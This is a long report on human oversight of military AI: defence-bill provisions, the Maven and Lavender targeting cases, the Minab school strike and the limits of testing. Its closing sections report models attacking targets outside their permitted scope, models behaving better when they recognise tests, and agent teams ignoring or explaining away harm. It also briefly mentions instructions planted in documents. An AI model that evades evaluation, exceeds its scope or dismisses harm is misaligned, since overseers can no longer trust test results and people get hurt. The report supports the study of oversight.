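The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds some detail to it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms that let them take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets. NOTUS points out that the text still doesn't specify what human judgment involves. Even with these controls and records, an officer might not have enough time to use them.

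The draft also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona sought this provision, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

Two other provisions would be new. One would write the senior reviews into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish them by revising its own directive. The other would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Sagan found that US nuclear commanders habitually played down such incidents. The repository could counter that habit and would let crews learn of rare faults they have not met themselves, but it would depend on honest reports.

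The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which the draft would not do.

By mid-October the full House of Representatives had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones. Negotiators often alter or drop a committee's proposals before the final version, so the Senate's June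 wording should not be treated as law.

### Three of ten posts

Rules like these need people to apply them. On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of how the Pentagon carries out its responsible-AI policy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. In April, four years after the department's implementation plan appeared, 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete.

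The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. GAO recommended dealing with the staff shortage and giving the council a formal charter.

These numbers matter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to be consistent with the implementation plan to pass either senior review. For part of the plan, the reviewers may have little to compare a weapon with. The count of 64 efforts is limited evidence, because the efforts are not equally important and many have nothing to do with weapons. A small staff can do good work, but three people cannot follow many programmes closely, and the number of programmes is about to grow. Hegseth has announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone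 efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also impose their own limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with measures that the Arms Control Association calls coercive and unprecedented for a prominent American technology company.

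Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, rather than a tool's maker, should decide how the armed forces use it. NSPM-11 later made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

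Each side has a reasonable fear. A commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle, and nobody elected the company to set military policy. But refusing to sell software for a particular purpose is different from disabling a system already in use, and the supplier may know better than its customer how often the model fails. Its refusal would add a check by people outside the chain of command, who are less likely to share the assumptions of those inside it.

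### Rules elsewhere

The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its training clause asks states to train both the people who approve the use of AI and those who operate it to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause is more specific than Directive 3000.09, but such training did not reduce missed events in Skitka's flight simulations.

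NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles closely resemble the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and they leave the details to each member state. Britain's detailed rules are in JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy. It covers AI throughout defence, including the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the organisation, which extends command oversight to the years before a system enters service.

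Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but by mid-2026 governments had not agreed on one. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Governments also disagree about what a ban would cover. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used without a data link to an operator against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but its maker disputed this, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell who was right.

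### Nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have gone further in their public statements. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public commitment. But as far as outsiders know, even Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for retaliating after the leadership has died, leaves the launch to officers in a bunker.

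The American commitment of 2022 is broader than the agreement with China, because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision. This matters because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in warning computers. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still have kept full human control over the decision. Like the agreement with China, the Senate committee's ban does not cover the information behind the decision.

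It is also uncertain how firm the American position now is. In October 2024 the Biden administration forbade government agencies to use AI in ways that would remove humans from nuclear decisions. The ban was in guidance issued with a national security memorandum, and NSPM-11 has since rescinded both. The two-person rules and launch codes still require people to act, and NSPM-11 does not propose to change them. The Senate's clause would restore an explicit ban that only Congress could remove.

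No country can easily check whether another is keeping such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they cannot see whether an officer weighs a computer's recommendation or merely confirms it.

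## Human review of targets at high speed and volume

An officer who has only a few seconds to consider a computer's recommendation can do little except confirm it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought people could probably understand any machine they built, given enough time. But a machine that works much faster than its operators may finish its task before they understand what it is doing, and their criticism will then come too late.

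Wiener's main example was a type of program that played checkers and learned from records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the person who programmed it. He also warned that being able to switch a machine off is not enough. Patients with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator who can stop a machine may lack the information to know when to do so.

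Wiener expected that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to fire missiles. The machines would have to learn from war games, because a real nuclear war might leave nobody alive to learn from it. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine's decisions might win "a nominal victory on points" but destroy the country.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962) later called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*.

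Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's argument about time, because a machine with no will of its own can still carry out a mistaken instruction before anyone notices the mistake. His point is more useful after an accident, because it directs investigators to what people put into the machine.

### How many targets people can check

A simple formula gives the number of targets a staff can review:

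checks per day = (reviewers ÷ people per check) × (working minutes ÷ minutes per check)

Suppose 20 people work in pairs, each on one 12-hour shift a day, and spend 10 minutes on each target. Each pair can check 72 targets per shift, so the ten pairs can check 720 a day. These figures are illustrative and make no allowance for meals, handovers or fatigue.

A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes one every 86 seconds on average. The same ten pairs would have 7.2 minutes for each target. If they spent 10 minutes on each, 280 targets would remain unchecked at the end of the day, and a commander would have to postpone those strikes or go ahead without the check.

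| Time per check, in pairs | Targets 20 people can check in a day | People needed to check 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 240 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 720 | 28 |
| 1 minute | 7,200 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 21,600 | 2 |

However, reviewers can start work before the strikes do. Planners can examine a barracks or a bridge months before a war. If the ten pairs reviewed the list over the two days before the first strikes, they would have 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. Time is short for targets that nobody knew about in advance, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter.

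### From detection to approval in Maven

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Once people have confirmed the AI's label on an object and selected the object as a target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike it and suggests a direction of attack and a munition. A commander then decides whether to strike. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, Anthropic's Claude model added a layer of reasoning within Maven.

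Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study for CSET, that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people on 12-hour shifts would have 24 hours of labour available for each target. Twenty people would have 14.4 minutes, or 7.2 minutes if they worked in pairs. Much of the larger staff's time probably went on work that software does well, such as finding records and copying coordinates between systems. But people who handle a file by hand sometimes notice errors in it. The comparison measures only output, so it doesn't show how many errors the larger staff caught.

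According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and with below 30% accuracy in conditions such as bad weather. Current models are probably much better. A reviewer with a clear picture can also quickly catch many recognition errors, such as a lorry labelled as a missile launcher. It takes longer to discover that a building has changed its use, because it may look the same in the picture.

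### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender during the war in Gaza to estimate how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to an armed group. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, the program had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

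At that pace, one officer could approve 2,160 people in a 12-hour shift. The officers also said the army had checked a sample and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If so, about 216 of the 2,160 would be wrongly marked, and checking their sex would catch very few of these errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender was for, but less over the reported 20-second checks, because busy officers can rush an independent examination even when the army requires one. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and outsiders cannot tell how common such short checks were.

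Later reporting focused more on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its conduct remained lawful.

Limits on bystander deaths can matter more than the software. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on homes, each of which kills the target and five bystanders, and 10 of the 100 targets are the wrong people. A perfect identity check would cancel 10 strikes and save 60 lives. If commanders instead accepted only two bystander deaths per strike and chose weapons and timing to meet that limit, they would save 300 lives, even without correcting any misidentifications. Longer reviews can help enforce the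 limit commanders set, but they cannot make it stricter.

### The first day of the war with Iran

US forces used Maven on a much larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Brennan, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. At that average rate, the ten hypothetical pairs would have had 21 minutes per target.

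Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that operators had so little time to review targets that mistakes were inevitable. He also thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. Wiener feared a machine that would win on points while losing what mattered, and in Feldstein's account people made that mistake themselves by counting targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

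### What is known about the school in Minab

On the morning of that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that how many weapons hit the school and the full list of the dead were still unknown.

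The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Footage showed a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was calling such things mistakes and saying that "nobody did that on purpose".

The explanations for the mistake come mainly from unnamed officials. They told The New York Times that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Some officials thought the building was an arms depot, according to the Washington Post (2026).

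The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, gives the most specific account. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry.

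A more serious allegation suggests that somebody knew the data were old. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had bypassed repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

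### How far AI was to blame

Reports disagree about the role of AI in the Minab school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources with a similar view, and an article in Lawfare blamed the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. But Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the military's nearly finished investigation had found an overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a sharply partisan account of Bloomberg's story, does not explain how the military relied too much on AI.

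Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir's statement could be true even if the investigators found overreliance. Software that correctly displays an old record has not malfunctioned, but officers may trust the record more because it appears on a modern screen beside live data.

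It is unclear whether AI proposed the Minab compound as a target. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be right if the software mainly ranked targets already on the list. In that case, AI may have affected how soon the missiles came and how many other targets reviewers had to consider, but the error itself was years old.

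CNN's account of the bypassed warnings also fits poorly with simple automation bias. If officials declined the software's prompts to verify the data, they trusted its target list but not its alerts. The crew of USS Vincennes similarly trusted the label "F-14" on their display and overlooked the altitude shown by the same system.

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its findings. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November, a plan that Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also describes. The Pentagon had not released the report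 by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

### Which check should have caught the error

The first chance to catch the error was in the target database. Its main component, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. A replacement is years late, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. An automatic link between the analyst's tool and the database would probably have been enough to alert a planner to the school. The analyst objected almost seven years before the strike, so Wiener's worry about late criticism does not apply here.

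A no-strike list, which records schools, hospitals and other protected sites, could have blocked the target even if the database was wrong. Military experts told Semafor that planners would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. But the list is an independent check only if its entries come from different evidence. If staff use the military's own records to classify buildings for both lists, one error can put a school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. Some targeting experts have therefore suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. A map can also be wrong, and an enemy could label a headquarters as a school, so a person should investigate any mismatch rather than assume the map is correct.

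A second source of intelligence was probably the best opportunity to check the target in the final weeks. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

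Recent imagery would have been a useful second source, because it could show a playground or children arriving in the morning. The New York Times reported that planners had used seven-year-old imagery, which offers much less protection. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that US forces had not discussed the target with Israel beforehand. Israel might have known more, but its analysts could also have relied on data shared by the US.

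Human reviewers usually took their last look at a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, too late to reconstruct the history of every building. According to Semafor, reviewers who notice something odd can send a target for closer analysis by image-recognition software. They can notice it only if the image they are reviewing is recent enough to show it.

Legal review was the least likely to help. A military lawyer decides whether the law allows an attack on a target as the file describes it, and the file described part of a naval base. The lawyer is in a similar position to a missile officer who can confirm that a launch order is genuine but not that the reported attack that prompted it is real. But a lawyer can ask how old the evidence is and refuse to approve a target until someone updates the evidence.

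The law requires such care. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and described the school as "clearly identifiable". The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible. The alleged warnings could matter a great deal because courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them. An officer who never saw the analyst's note has a better defence than one who dismissed an alert.

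In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens after they do. He also asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). If the reports are right, the military had enough people and time to find the error before the war, but no dependable way to turn one analyst's doubt into a correction.

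### Minimum review times

One proposed remedy for rushed approval is a minimum review time, a set number of minutes that reviewers must have to examine a strike before anyone may approve it. If every target needed 30 minutes from two people, the formula gives 84 reviewers for 1,000 targets a day. That is more than four times the 20 people in the Army corps, but about 4% of the staff of 2,000 that Maven helped to replace. An armed force could therefore use a small part of the labour it has saved for slower checks and still strike as many prepared targets each day.

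The usual military objection is that delay also gets people killed. Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying towards an air-defence missile could die while an analyst completed a compulsory ten-minute review.

Conley's example is a good argument for fast warnings but a much weaker one for fast strikes. A false warning may make a pilot turn away for no reason, while a strike on a wrongly identified target can kill everyone in a building. The case for fast strikes is strongest when the warning and the strike concern the same weapon, such as a mobile launcher about to fire at a city or at troops.

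Suppose soldiers detect 100 possible launchers. A ten-minute check lets 20 real launchers escape, and each later kills one person on average. The check also prevents two mistaken strikes that would have killed five civilians each, so it prevents 10 deaths but leads to 20. If the targets are instead 100 fixed buildings that pose no immediate threat, the same check prevents 10 deaths and leads to almost none. This hypothetical example shows why a single minimum review time for all targets would be a poor rule.

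Commanders also have a reason to hit many fixed targets on the first day, before the enemy can disperse its forces or ready its air defences. They can do this without rushing the reviews, because staff can check a fixed target long before the war and then confirm shortly beforehand that nothing has changed. In July CENTCOM's commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. Few of the fixed targets on it can have been so urgent that another half-hour of checking would have changed the war.

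A sensible rule would set a long minimum review time for fixed targets near civilians, a shorter one for mobile targets, and none for an attack already under way. Commanders would need a way to waive the minimum, and many would be tempted to do so on busy days. The exception for "urgent military need" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons creates the same problem. Recording each waiver, with a name and a reason, would at least let investigators see whether exceptions had become routine.

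A minimum review time cannot make reviewers examine a target carefully. A tired reviewer can wait for the required time to pass and then approve the target. In Skitka's flight simulations, telling students they must verify the computer's advice had no reliable effect, and a compulsory wait could easily be just as ineffective. Even half an hour of carefully studying a 2019 photograph might not have revealed what the Minab building had become.

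Specifying what reviewers must see would probably help more. For example, they could be required to see an image taken within the past month and a current reason for treating the building as military, confirmed by someone who did not nominate it. Software could also block a target with expired data until a named officer supplied the missing evidence. The alerts CNN described seem to have worked more like command by negation, since the target went forward unless someone acted on the warning.

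Checking old records may not take prohibitively long. If 200 of 1,000 targets had expired data and each needed 30 minutes from a pair of analysts, ten pairs could finish in ten hours. That would fit into the day or two before the first strikes, although finding new imagery for difficult sites could take much longer.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had not ordered the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike. Such a review could show whether other targets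 on the list were based on equally old records.

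## Why checks and tests can miss an AI system's errors

The fault behind the Minab strike was probably an old database entry, which an analyst could read and correct. Mistakes in an AI model are harder to find because they aren't written down as entries that someone can check. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples. The weights determine what the network does, but an analyst who read them couldn't tell why it labelled a particular lorry as a missile launcher.

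Older military automation was easier to inspect. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, investigators could read the Patriot software's classification criteria and recommend narrower ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radars. It attacks without further human input, but its simple tracking functions make it predictable. Rules written for such weapons do not address systems whose reasoning is opaque, whose behaviour shifts with new inputs, or whose performance drifts after they enter service.

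A learned system's errors also tend to look plausible. In June 1980, officers dismissed a false warning of attack partly because the numbers on their screens made no sense. A language model's mistakes, by contrast, usually come in fluent prose with reasons attached. An image classifier that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher puts the same box around it as around a real launcher.

### Two models with the same wrong answer

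Double verification by a second model, preferably one from another company, works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

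Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any link between them.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people working separately would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. This would distort the results most for the best models, which make few real errors.

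Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. They began with an existing formula, called error consistency:

*k* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For these models, *k* is 0 if they agree on 82% of questions and 1 if they always agree. Goel and colleagues adapted the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to every option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made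 only a slight difference, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The original formula shows how much less protection a second model gives when its errors overlap with the first's. Suppose two models label contacts as hostile or harmless, and each is right 90% of the time. If *k* is 0, both are wrong on about 1% of contacts, so the second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If *k* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, they agree on 91% of contacts and are both wrong on about 5.5%, so the second model catches only 45% of those mistakes. With only two labels, models that are both wrong must also agree, so one will appear to the crew to confirm the other. Adding a third similar model would help little, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

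Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it marked wrong answers correct if they matched its own mistakes, and marked right answers wrong if it had got the question wrong. It therefore overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge written answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67%, although the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

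Neither group tested military images or sensor data. Models might share fewer mistakes on such data, or more if their developers all train them on the same few pictures of enemy equipment.

### Teams of agents that check less

Developers also combine AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out long tasks, into teams that divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write software that uses medical records to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

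The instructions required the agents to write software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and spent no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

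On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent are therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to search the agents' records for an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data and less likely to notice harm. When they noticed it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task. The pattern resembles Sagan's social shirking and the conduct of the officer on USS Vincennes who passed on a report of a descent without reading his own console. The agents' behaviour may be more excusable, since developers train them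 to stay within the task they are given.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chats did not reliably help either. Teams did better when one agent was the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and best when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. The safety lead made teams test and repair more, while the specification seems to have made individual agents more cautious. SUBSAFE similarly gives authority to a separate office, which can stop work.

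However, the sepsis score measures caution more than accuracy, because software that treats more people catches more sepsis but also treats more patients who don't have it. The drop in testing is worrying whether missed sepsis or unnecessary treatment matters more. The study tested only teams made up of identical copies of one model.

### What a test can certify

Even a perfect test record can show only that a system's error rate is probably below some limit. If a system makes dangerous errors at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ *p* faultless tests. It takes about 3,000 such tests to show that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, and about 60,000 to show that it errs less than once in 20,000, which is roughly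 the rate per sortie at which Patriot shot down friendly jets in 2003.

Simulators can supply those numbers. But the calculation is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet in service, which they seldom are in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The failure can be subtler if a system's training data covered many climates but its field tests all took place in temperate Europe. Engineers who keep adjusting the system to do well in those tests can make it worse in the tropics without finding out.

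An enemy can also turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a classifier gets 1 vehicle in 1,000 wrong, always because of one unusual pattern of camouflage netting. Testers would see about three errors in 3,000 trials and might accept that. An enemy who discovered the pattern could put the netting on every vehicle. This is why the Pentagon's directive requires tests against an adaptive enemy, but testers can try only the tricks they think of. Testers of language models also have to consider planted text, because a model that summarises captured documents may follow an instruction hidden in one of them.

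Updating a system also makes its earlier test results less reliable. Programmers who change conventional software can compare the two versions line by line and focus their tests on what changed. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight at once, so a new version may be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that certification procedures still reflect conventional systems and offer few standards for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its own safety assessment, including the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. In that case, a good record with one model is weak evidence about a larger successor.

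### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during a security exercise, which prompted a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to attack a target outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, and later Anthropic models in 1% or fewer.

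This looks like a large improvement, but the later models also showed much more awareness of the test. Mythos 5's written reasoning included the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models would behave better in real use or had only become better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

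A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, they will measure 0.05% and conclude that it is ten times safer, although it still breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks.

If the later models were as aggressive as Mythos 5 and held back only when they recognised a test, they would have had to recognise about 98% of the institute's exercises to bring the rate down from 60% to 1%. The stated grounds for stopping in their reasoning were also mostly scope or harm, whereas Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles. Both points suggest some real improvement, but a model that suspects a test may well produce the reasoning its testers hope to see.

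Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. Mistaking a real crisis for an exercise would matter more to a commander, because the model might recommend steps it would otherwise advise against. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models have shown the belief that they are in a simulation even in real use.

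Questioning a model cannot replace observing how it acts. In a related experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued an attack even though, when asked separately about the same situation, they answered that it would harm real people.

Outside reviewers have raised similar doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessments, which examine whether its models reliably act as intended. In March, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, warned that test recognition might have weakened the results. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and saw so much test recognition that it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, according to a company document quoted by Ivanov. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that test recognition may be more common than it believes.

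METR's staff reviewed that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, as Anthropic had argued, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

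The risk that a system will behave differently when it detects a test mainly affects the language models that summarise intelligence and draft plans, since an image classifier cannot detect that it is being tested. Military exercises may be easy for language models to recognise because they often feature invented countries and unusually eventful days.

### Language models in nuclear war games

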